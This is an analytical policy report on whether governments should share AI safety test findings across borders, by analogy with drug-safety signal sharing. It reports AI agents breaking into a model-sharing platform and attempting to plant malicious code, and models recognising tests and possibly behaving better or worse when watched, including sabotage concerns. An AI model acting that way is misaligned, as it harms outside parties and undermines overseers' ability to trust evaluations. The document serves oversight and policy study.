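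Britain and the United States have an agreement to share information, a memorandum of understanding signed in April 2024 for what were then their AI safety institutes. The two countries planned to share information about the institutes' work as far as national law allowed, develop common ways of testing models, carry out at least one joint test of a publicly available model, and explore staff exchanges. Later that year the institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results.

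Joint testing removes much of the need for a warning, because both governments see the same results, but it works only if the company gives the model to both. When one institute finds a danger alone, the 2024 agreement amounts to a general intention to share. Neither government appears to have published a rule on when one institute must warn the other, how quickly, or what the other may do with the information. AISI still described the American centre as a partner in October 2026, so the relationship has outlasted the name changes, but that doesn't show how many findings they share.

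The AI Security Institute (AISI) also announced a closer partnership with Australia's institute in May 2026, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI. Either arrangement could lead officials to contact each other about a dangerous model. But AISI presents both as general collaboration, and its announcements do not show whether the partners have agreed how to handle a confidential finding.

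### What the Network does

The Network, the international group of government testing bodies, has ten members. They work mainly on how to test AI and have run joint exercises to compare their methods. The United States helped lead the first exercise, in November 2024.

The third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists the participants as Australia, Singapore, Japan, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. The United States is the only current member missing from the list, and the page does not explain why.

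The participants examined fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. They wanted to know how to test an agent properly, since an agent can take dangerous steps to reach an acceptable result, and a check of its final answer would miss them. Australia's Department of Industry says the main aim was to improve the tests, not rank the models. Such an exercise could still reveal something alarming about a particular product, but its purpose was not to produce warnings.

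In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul, alongside a major machine learning conference, and completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*. The document is for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the company that made the model, and covers automated tests, in which a computer grades the model's answers. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to decide first what they want to measure and why, then choose suitable tests and document exactly how they run them. It also advises them to try to draw out the model's best performance, since a poorly chosen prompt can make a capable model look weak.

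The document leaves out many of the tests most likely to reveal a serious danger, including attempts to break a model's safeguards and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. It gives only limited help with testing agents and leaves their special problems to other guides. It also doesn't cover how to interpret the results. Its chapters run from setting objectives to fixing faults in the test software, and none deals with telling another government what a test has found.

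Members discussed disclosure separately. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper by Canada's institute on what evaluators should share. The Canadian institute favours being as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods, but withholding sensitive details that could help an attacker, such as test questions about weapons or techniques for defeating safeguards. Publishing test questions can also spoil a test, since companies may end up training later models on them. This advice is about publication, so a government that receives only the public version still needs another way to get the withheld details.

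No published Network text appears to cover members sharing confidential findings with each other. They may do so anyway, and officials who meet regularly will know whom to call. The Seoul meeting was a poor setting for sharing such findings because company leaders and campaigners also attended. The members' next task is to agree on further guidance, particularly for testing AI agents.

### The dispute over access

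In September 2026 the American government interfered with the first step in this process, AISI's access to the models. Early that month the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in the Commons with the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Burnham, who as health minister had promised to improve information sharing after the Northwick Park drug trial, acknowledged that AI posed risks to national security.

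In a letter published by UK Parliament on 4 September, the chair of a Commons committee asked the British government whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The letter came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

AISI did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had announced that only a group of American organisations could use the model. The company said it was working with the American government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

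On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Stan recounts that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. An American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

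This reasoning has some merit. If a new model can find flaws in government software, officials need time to fix them before more people can use the model. But Britain also has systems to protect, and if the American review lasts until the model's release, AISI cannot help find problems before then.

On 11 October, *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed the report, which credited private lobbying by Narayan. Butcher describes the original intervention as an order, while Politico called it a request. A request could have been enough to end access, because the companies had never been obliged to give AISI their models.

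Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days for the interruption matches the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1 the gap was probably longer than a month, if that was the model the *Financial Times* had written about in early September. The AI Security Institute (AISI) would have lost some of that time anyway. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the July incident and could resume most of its testing only at the end of September. During most of the dispute, AISI could not have run its most dangerous tests on the new model even if Anthropic had supplied it.

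Britain regained its access through lobbying, and neither government appears to have published any guarantee that it will last.

### The letter of 29 November

AISI's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, and AISI published the letter the next day at his request (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), quotes this, the letter's main conclusion.

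The directors were particularly worried about companies using AI to build their next models. If this continued, AI might eventually improve itself without human involvement, a prospect they thought had "come a lot closer in recent months". They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

This warning concerned the direction of the whole industry, whereas the one about cheating concerned a fault in a named product. No single company could fix the problem by changing one model. The warning was published, so every foreign government could read it within a day of Burnham receiving it. They could not check it as easily, because much of the relevant evidence is inside the companies.

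Burnham presented the warning to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". He wants the G20, a group of large economies, to adopt it while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. The G20 includes China, which is not in the Network, but excludes the Network members Kenya and Singapore. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20's meeting in Miami.

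*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles for the agreement. First, people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Second, governments and the public should learn of the risks, and developers should be open about what they know and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, AI should serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it.

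Burnham also offered other countries the use of AISI's expertise, which could help a government that has no testers of its own, provided that AISI has access to the model. The offer does not include a promise to send other governments AISI's confidential findings. The second principle comes closest to a duty to share, but its specific obligations fall on developers. As the Prime Minister's Office worded them, none of the four principles would require a government that discovers a danger to tell other governments.

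## Whether an AI test finding is evidence of the same kind as a drug signal

A government that wanted the Manchester Compact to include a duty to warn other countries could point to medicines regulators, who have passed on their suspicions about drugs for more than half a century. The argument for treating AI test findings in the same way has five premises:

1. An AI test finding is provisional evidence, and it improves when other people check it.
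2. People in many countries use the same AI product.
3. Governments that receive a warning can act on it.
4. Governments can share secrets with each other and still protect them.
5. Governments can make AI companies report what they know.

If all five premises are true, a government that finds a danger and keeps quiet exposes other countries to it for no good reason. The argument can still hold if one premise is false. For example, if companies cannot be forced to report, governments could still share what their own testers find. But premises 3 to 5, on governments' powers and their trust in each other, matter only if the evidence is worth sharing and applies abroad, which depends on premises 1 and 2.

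### What is uncertain in each case

A drug-safety signal usually starts with people who have come to harm. When 12 patients on a new drug suffer liver failure, the harm is clear, but it is uncertain whether the drug caused it.

With an AI test finding, the doubt is about whether anyone will be harmed. If a tester asks a model for help growing a dangerous pathogen and gets a detailed answer, the tester knows that the model produced it. But nobody has been hurt, and perhaps nobody will be. For harm to occur, somebody would have to want to use the pathogen, get the same answer from the version on sale, obtain the materials and carry out the work correctly.

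Unlike a medicines regulator using VigiBase, an AI tester knows how many times the model had the chance to do something dangerous, and can therefore calculate a rate. The tester can also change one thing at a time, for example by making the same request with the model's safeguards on and then off. A tester can often repeat an experiment the same day, whereas a regulator with 12 worrying cases may have to wait months for more.

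### Three dangerous answers in twenty runs

If a British tester makes the same request 20 times and gets a dangerous answer three times, the observed rate is 15%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 3% to 38%. If the true rate were 3%, the tester would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more dangerous answers, and if it were 38%, about a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer.

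The British tester warns a Japanese colleague, who makes the request 200 times and gets 30 dangerous answers.

| Tester | Runs | Dangerous answers | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | 20 | 3 | 15% | 3% to 38% |
| Japanese | 200 | 30 | 15% | 10% to 21% |
| Both together | 220 | 33 | 15% | 11% to 20% |

Ten times as many runs make the interval about a third as wide, because chance error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs. Adding the British runs to the Japanese ones barely changes the result. The Japanese tester benefited from knowing what to look for. VigiBase helps a small country's regulator in a different way, by supplying cases from other countries that are themselves the evidence it lacks.

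The British tester did not need a precise rate before sending the warning, because a malicious user can keep asking. If each attempt has a 15% chance of producing the dangerous answer, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have about an 80% chance of producing it at least once. Even at 3%, a hundred attempts would have about a 95% chance. Precision matters more when the danger comes from the model's ordinary behaviour. For example, a business choosing an AI agent would care a great deal whether the agent breaks the rules in 3% or 38% of its tasks.

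Real tests vary from run to run in the same way. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the results of the Network's July 2025 joint exercise in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. In the hacking part, two openly released models each attempted 79 puzzles ten times. One model solved 45 of the puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the second model did the same with 39. A tester who ran each puzzle once could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion on roughly half of them. Most of the gain in certainty came from the first five attempts, and the uncertainty intervals were still wide after ten.

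### Mistakes that repetition leaves in place

More runs reduce chance error, but they don't correct a fault in the test itself. In the exercise, the instructions for one puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle required a file from the internet. The file opened in a web browser, but the test machine could not reach the site, and each of the two models failed all ten of its attempts. The machine probably caused these twenty failures, so they are not strong evidence that the models lacked the skill. A tester in another country who used the same software could have got the same result.

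Poor prompts and settings are harder to notice because they cause no visible failure. Seah and colleagues tried two prompts meant to encourage the models to reason in steps, and both lowered the scores on these puzzles. One model's average success rate fell from 67.5% to about 62%. Its score also dropped by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings for randomness in its answers. Two testers who chose the same bad setting would get matching results and both underestimate the model. Repeating the test many times would narrow the interval around their estimate without correcting the error.

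The number of governments behind a finding can also exceed the number of independent experiments. Singapore ran the main tests in the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The other participants helped to translate the tasks and grade the results, and France and South Korea also ran their own variations. Grading by several countries is a useful check. For example, Canada's institute compared human judgements of the Farsi results with those of two AI judges, and found that the humans disagreed with one in 22% of cases and with the other in 27%. But grading by several countries cannot reveal a fault in the set-up that all the graders take for granted.

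*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) accounts for this problem by recording who designed each test, who ran the models and who took part in the Network's exercises. It covers three exercises and found no published exercise after July 2025. Governments have therefore had little practice checking each other's results.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, any resulting error affects everyone who tests that model. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the records of 413 test conversations and 333 real ones, and asked them which were which. A score of 0.5 would mean guessing, and 1 would mean that a model always rated a test as more test-like than a real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest.

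These scores show what models can do when asked, but not whether they think about being tested unprompted or behave differently as a result. Evidence on whether such thinking changes behaviour is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. When the experimenters suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test, it took more covert actions, and when they introduced such reasoning, it took fewer. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and others in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

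*SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models that control robots, shows how hard it is to tell whether suspecting a test changes a model's behavior. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may make the model more careful, or the model may be more likely to suspect a test in situations where it would have been careful anyway. In one episode, a model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation and that the right response might be to refuse, but then carried out the dangerous instruction.

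If models do behave better when they detect a test, this mainly weakens reassuring results. AISI had four models from Anthropic and OpenAI act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and found no case of them sabotaging safety research. But AISI acknowledged in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that it might not catch a model that sabotages work only when it is confident of escaping notice. If a second government ran the same simulation and also found no sabotage, its result would add little reassurance.

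A finding that a model can do something dangerous is usually more robust than a finding about how it tends to behave. A model that has written working attack code in a test can write attack code, whether or not it detected the test. The main risk of overstating the danger comes from grading, since an answer can look dangerous but be useless in practice. Findings about behavior are less secure because a model may behave well when it detects a test. Li and colleagues point out that it may also behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A cheating rate measured in a test could therefore be too high or too low.

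Premise 1 is true as long as the people checking a finding do more than repeat the test. They should first run the test unchanged to see whether the result recurs, then change the prompts, the software and the graders. The original tester has to send enough detail for both steps. Without that detail, a warning that a model can help make a pathogen would give another government a reason to worry but no good way to check.

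### Whether it is the same product everywhere

Premise 2 looks obviously true of drugs. The same medicine may have different names in Ghana and Canada, but it contains the same active ingredient. The rough equivalent in an AI model is its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. A company can offer a model with identical weights worldwide. However, people use a system built around the model, with its own instructions, filters and tools.

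*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that regulators pay too much attention to the trained model and too little to the system it runs in. A model can become more capable after training if it gets more time to work on each problem or makes many attempts. It can also gain abilities from tools and a lasting memory, which let it work as an agent. A tester who gave the model one attempt and no tools may have examined something much weaker than the product customers later build with it.

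Safeguards vary too, even between customers using the same model. Ansari gives the example of Google's cloud service, which hosts Anthropic's models and scans users' images for child abuse material, in addition to Anthropic's own filters. OpenAI offers a filtering service that a customer's software must call separately, so a customer could leave it out. A tester might therefore get past the safeguards in one version of a product with a method that fails in another, or see a request blocked that another version would allow.

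Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, changes the model's weights. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) warns that businesses adapting a model for their own purposes can weaken its safety features without meaning to. Anyone with suitable computers can fine-tune an open-weight model, so a government could receive a warning about the original while its citizens are mostly using altered copies.

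Some changes matter less than they appear to. In the Network's hacking tests, Seah and colleagues removed one of the tools that the models used to run commands or programs. Success rates fell, but the models often found a simple workaround, such as using the remaining tool to do the missing one's job. The workarounds took much more computation. Without its tool for running Python programs, one model processed about 120 times as much text on one set of puzzles. A warning about these models' hacking skills would still have applied to a version without that tool, although that version would have needed more computation.

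The same AI product can behave differently from one country to another because of language, even if nobody alters it. In the tests on fraud and leaks, a large closed model behaved safely in 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. A smaller open-weight model did so in 24.4% and 20.5%. But when the user's own request was harmless, including when an attacker had hidden malicious instructions in the material, both models were safer in Farsi. Canada's institute suspected that this was because the models were worse at following the Farsi instructions and using the tools, and it expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A medicines regulator faces a similar problem when a drug such as gefitinib works better in one population than another, but it rarely has to worry that the drug itself will change.

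How far a warning applies abroad depends on what the tester found. A dangerous ability in the model's weights is present wherever the model is used. Filters may stop ordinary users from reaching it, but they don't remove it, and better tools can make it more dangerous. A method of bypassing the safeguards is specific to one version on one service, and the company may have fixed the weakness by the time another government reads the warning. A tendency to cheat falls somewhere between these cases, since different instructions or tools might change it.

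A useful warning would identify the exact version of the model and describe its filters, tools, prompts, settings and language. These details would identify the tested system, much as the WHODrug dictionary identifies medicines in VigiBase. Without them, two governments that had tested different products could believe they disagreed about the same one.

A finding can also apply to products other than the one tested. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that a technique for defeating one model's safeguards often works on models from other companies. After the Rennes drug trial, the FDA took about seven months to establish that similar drugs did not share the danger. An AI tester could try the technique on a dozen other models within days. If it worked, every country using an affected model would have a reason to want the warning.

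Premise 2 is true of the model but only partly true of the system around it. That is enough to justify sharing a finding, but another government cannot assume the finding applies unchanged to the product its citizens use.

### What researchers have proposed to borrow

Researchers who want to apply lessons from drug regulation to AI governance have mostly looked at adverse event reports, which concern harm to people already using AI. Gailmard and colleagues, who make the fullest case for this approach, examined 11 reporting systems used in the United States in fields such as drugs, aviation and computer security. They recommend that developers be required to report a narrow set of severe events, that users be able to report voluntarily, and that the law protect those who report promptly and honestly. Near misses could count as well as injuries, but a report is always "triggered by a realized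 event", so a dangerous answer in a laboratory would not normally qualify.

Collecting reports of harm from AI models supplements testing before release, because tests cannot anticipate everything people will do with a general-purpose model. Medicines regulators collect reports for much the same reason. Reports alone cannot show how common a harm is unless somebody knows how much people use the product.

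Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine industries, including pharmaceuticals, nuclear power and dams. They call a flaw in a system an "issue" and an event that harmed someone, or could have, an "incident". By these definitions, a model's ability to write malicious code is an issue. In AISI's July 2026 test, an agent tried and failed to put such code into a public project, which was a near miss and therefore an incident. Wei and Heim designed their proposals for incidents, so most AI test findings would fall outside them.

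Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, treat the number of recorded AI incidents as a noisy signal, much as epidemiologists treat early case counts in an outbreak. The number can rise because a product has become more dangerous, more people are using it, or journalists have become interested. They propose that experts weigh the counts against usage figures and then place each type of harm in one of six phases, from no known cases, through rapid growth, to rare and under control.

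The proposal was tried on self-driving cars, for which California requires companies to report both collisions and miles driven. Between 2014 and early 2025, a public database recorded 75 incidents, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. Statistical models were not good enough to identify the phase by themselves, so the proposal relies on expert judgement, as drug regulators do. But an AI model's ability to help make a pathogen would stay in the first phase, with no incidents to count, until somebody used it.

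*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) also cites pharmacovigilance as a precedent and concentrates on interpreting incidents. Ansari comes closer to test findings. He recommends that regulators monitor what AI systems can do in use, as they do with drugs, so that the monitoring does not depend on the companies. For formal test results, he separately suggests that countries that signed an agreement could require technical proof that a particular test had run and produced a particular result, and could set up a shared authority to verify it. He does not take that idea from medicines.

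The Californian proposal comes closest to the kind of sharing discussed here. Like the others, Bommasani and colleagues define reportable events by the harm they cause, but they also want a way to send outside testers' findings to everyone who may need to act. For example, if an image generator readily produced child abuse material, the suppliers of its training data and the businesses using it would both need to know. They suggest that the same infrastructure could probably also carry incident reports. However, they focus mainly on companies in an AI product's supply chain and do not set out a system for governments to warn each other.

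They raise the possibility of excusing a developer from some compulsory incident reports if it tests a model well enough before release and publishes a summary. But drug companies must report what happens after sale however much testing they have done, and AI developers have no better claim to an exemption.

### Which stages of signal handling fit

The EU's procedure for a suspected drug harm goes from detection to a recommendation for action. Some of its stages suit AI test findings better than others.

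| Stage | Fit with AI test findings |
|---|---|
| Detection | Poor. A tester sees the dangerous answer directly and has no need to search millions of reports for unusual combinations. |
| Validation | Good. Someone reads the answers, checks that the test worked and asks an expert whether the content is really dangerous. |
| Confirmation | Very good. A second tester can repeat the experiment and then vary it. |
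| Prioritisation | Good. Officials can rank findings by the severity of the possible harm, the number of likely users and the time left before release. |
| Assessment | Partial. Testers can measure what the model does, but experts have to estimate whether anyone would come to harm. |
| Recommendation | Depends on whether the government that receives it has any power over the model. |

Statistical screening, including UMC's Information Component, would be useful for the incident reports that Gailmard and others want to collect, but it would help little when a tester has three dangerous answers from a model.

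Assessment is the hardest stage to transfer. PRAC could compare the clots that Diane-35 caused with the benefits to women with severe acne, because doctors had decades of experience with both. A committee assessing a model that can help make a pathogen would have no cases to study, and would not want to wait for one. It would have to rely on experts' opinions about how many people might try to make a pathogen and how much the model would help them. Two governments could accept the same test result and still reach very different conclusions.

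The standard for raising a drug signal, that a suspicion is likely enough to justify checking, transfers more easily to AI tests. Three dangerous answers in 20 runs would meet it if the harm were serious. The British tester in the example should therefore contact the Japanese one as soon as an expert has read the three answers and someone has confirmed that the test worked. The 200 further runs can come afterwards.

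## Whether AI testers have the powers and trust that drug sharing relies on

The usefulness of the British tester's warning to a Japanese colleague about three dangerous answers depends on the last three premises. The Japanese government must be able to act on the danger (premise 3) and must keep the details secret (premise 4). Both governments would also know more if companies had to report their own findings (premise 5).

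### What a warned government can do

A medicines regulator that hears a drug is killing people can stop its sale or ask an authority with that power to do so. Most AI testing bodies, including AISI and CAISI, can only advise. In August 2026 the White House finished a framework for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks, but companies can decline to take part (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026).

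The EU has gone further. Its AI Act puts the European Commission, through its AI Office, in charge of general-purpose models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access to the source code (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 92*). It can also request that a company add safeguards, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

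On paper, these powers are close to a medicines regulator's, but the Commission has only begun to use them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began.

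When a journalist asked in September about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU. By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

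No government can recall a model once its weights are public. When a regulator bans a drug, the remaining tablets run out or expire, but copies of an open-weight model do not expire, and anyone who has one can make more. The Commission could ask the company to take down its own copy, but that would not remove the thousands on other people's computers.

A warning can still give a government time to take precautions that require no power over the model's maker. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If that gap lasts, a government that hears of a dangerous ability in a new closed model has several months before anyone can download something similar. It could repair its own networks and tell hospitals and banks to do the same. If the danger were biological, it could ask companies that make DNA to screen their orders more carefully. It could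 also keep the model out of government offices.

Closed models have one advantage over drugs, which is that the company runs the model itself and can change it for every customer at once. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI said it could rapidly return to an earlier version of a model worldwide. It had done this after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. The Chinese company Z.ai said it could do the same within 12 hours, but it also publishes the weights of models such as GLM-5.2 and cannot change the copies people have downloaded.

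A government with no legal power could therefore end a danger worldwide within a day by persuading one company to act. If the company refused, most governments would have no law designed to compel it. Premise 3 is true of precautions but, outside the EU, mostly false of removing a dangerous model from the market.

### Sharing a finding without the method

A full account of an AI test finding might teach someone to make a weapon. A leaked FDA file on liver failure would not, though it might help a rival company or frighten patients. Some of the AI finding may also be classified, in which case officials could not legally send the full account abroad.

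A tester could deal with this by sharing a finding in layers.

| What the tester shares | What the other government could do | What a leak could do |
|---|---|---|
| Severity grade, type of harm and exact model version | Take precautions, question the company, plan its own test | Tell attackers which model to try |
| Test design and scores, without the answers | Repeat the test and vary it | Help attackers ask better questions, or let companies train models on the test |
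| The dangerous answers or the way past the safeguards | Judge whether the content would really work | Help somebody cause the harm |

The first layer is enough for cheap precautions. Suppose repairing a country's hospital networks costs £2 million, and a successful attack on them would cost £100 million. The repairs are worth paying for if they reduce the chance of a successful attack by more than 2 percentage points. A health ministry could sensibly start the repairs on a trusted ally's word. Blocking a product that millions of people use would cost far more, so the government would want to check the finding first.

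A capable tester, such as the Japanese one in the example, can also work out where to look from a severity grade alone, but a country with no testers would have to take the grade on trust.

Grades are useful only if both sides mean the same thing by them. In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries met in London to discuss serious AI incidents. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, the report of their session, describes disagreement even over what counts as an incident. Some definitions require actual harm, while others include near misses. To agree on a scale, testers could separately grade the same twenty published findings and then discuss the ones they graded differently. Each warning should also state how many runs the tester made, whether an expert read the answers, and whether the model's filters were on.

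The objection that governments may not want to share is harder to answer. A model that can find unknown flaws in software threatens a country's networks, but it is also useful to that country's spies, who might prefer that other governments left the flaws unfixed. The White House wanted to secure American systems before Britain's testers saw the newest models. A medicines regulator has almost no reason of this kind to withhold reports that a drug causes liver failure.

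A government that keeps a test finding about a commercial model secret gains only a brief advantage, because customers abroad will have the model within weeks of its release. If allies' networks are still unprotected by then, systems that the government itself relies on may be at risk too. This is a good argument for telling close allies, but a much weaker one for telling a rival, and it may not apply to every member of the Network.

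EU law, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, already allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. The EMA and the FDA share information on a similar basis. But AISI and CAISI are testing bodies with no regulatory powers, so lawyers might dispute whether they qualify. If they do not, the Commission would need a different partner in each government or a change in the law.

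Regulators keep their non-binding promises to protect confidential drug information because they would lose their partners' trust if they leaked it. The same threat would discourage leaks of AI test findings, but it could not undo one, since nobody can take back instructions for causing harm. Testers should therefore send the second layer only to partners that can run the test, and keep the third themselves. An expert from another government could travel to read the answers in a secure room.

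Premise 4 holds for a severity grade among countries that trust each other. It is doubtful for the test design and mostly false for the dangerous answers.

### What the law makes AI companies report

Three laws require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026), and New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect in January 2027).

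| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | The legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government |
| RAISE Act | An office in New York's financial services department | 72 hours | "Other governmental entities" |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Foreign regulators with a confidentiality arrangement |

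Under both American laws, a company must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice, which companies can choose to sign, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on severity and calls for a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem.

None of these laws would normally require a company to report that its model gave a dangerous answer in a test. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Two involve death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after the developer loses control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single event. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer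 to get around the developer's controls, in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The New York State Senate used the same definition in the RAISE Act.

These definitions leave out a lot. When the Mythos 5 agent tried to plant malicious code during AISI's tests, California's law probably did not require Anthropic to report it, because nobody was hurt and the agent was deceiving strangers rather than Anthropic. Both laws also cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so neither would apply to a dangerous model trained with fewer.

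Other governments will learn little from the incident reports themselves. According to CalMatters (2025), members of the public cannot obtain California's reports through records requests, and even lawmakers may see versions that omit what companies call trade secrets. SB 53 does not list foreign governments among those who may receive a report. New York's law is worded loosely enough that its office might be able to send a report to London, but nothing requires it to. Both states will publish annual summaries without company names, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

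The two American laws do require large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and how far outside evaluators took part. Officials in Japan can read this summary as easily as those in California. But it may not be published until the day of release, and the company can remove details to protect trade secrets, public safety or American national security.

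act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a company's report of a serious AI incident is not an admission of wrongdoing in the EU. American drug law has the same rule for adverse event reports. The EU's reporting duty began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports his complaint, and also that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission whom to contact about enforcing the Act.

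None of these three laws requires a developer to tell one government what another government's testers found. The nearest equivalent to a drug company's duty to report foreign bans is the AI Office's power to demand documents. The Office could presumably ask OpenAI for AISI's results on a model, but it would first have to suspect there was something to ask about.

Companies' promises do not fill this gap. By late 2025, Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its basic safety standard. Google DeepMind aimed to tell "appropriate government authorities", without naming a country, if a model posed a serious, unaddressed risk to public safety. The Future of Life Institute found no such commitment from OpenAI or Meta. Chinese rules require companies to report unlawful AI-generated content to the authorities, but this requirement would not normally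 cover a dangerous ability that a tester found.

Legislators could also require a developer that receives a serious finding from any government's testers to send it confidentially to every participating government in whose country it plans to offer the model. The developer would have to forward the finding even if it disagreed, as drug companies must with case reports.

However, a company could avoid this duty by keeping foreign testers out, since AISI gets access to closed models only if their makers agree. Drug companies cannot do the same, because they cannot sell a medicine until a regulator has examined it. A forwarding duty would work best alongside compulsory testing, and on its own it might leave governments knowing less. Premise 5 is true in that governments can pass such laws, but so far they have written them for accidents.

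### What companies tell each other

Some companies already share test findings among themselves. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about serious risks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes three kinds of information that members can share: weaknesses in models, such as ways past their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and "capabilities of concern", which include helping with weapons or hacking, and acting without human control. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to design tests or improve safeguards.

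The British tester's finding would fit the agreement well, so Google could hear about a danger in an OpenAI model while the Japanese government knew nothing. In May 2026, the Forum was still exploring how to share with governments. It reports that the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member companies but gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much the companies tell each other. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was among the six companies.

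Medicines follow the reverse order, with companies required to report to regulators, who then talk to each other. The Forum opposes making its own exchange work this way. It argues that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting duties, and that voluntary channels are better suited to near misses and early warnings. The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the concern is reasonable. Governments could ask the Forum for copies of the most serious warnings and agree not to fine companies based on them.

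### Two countries make most of the models

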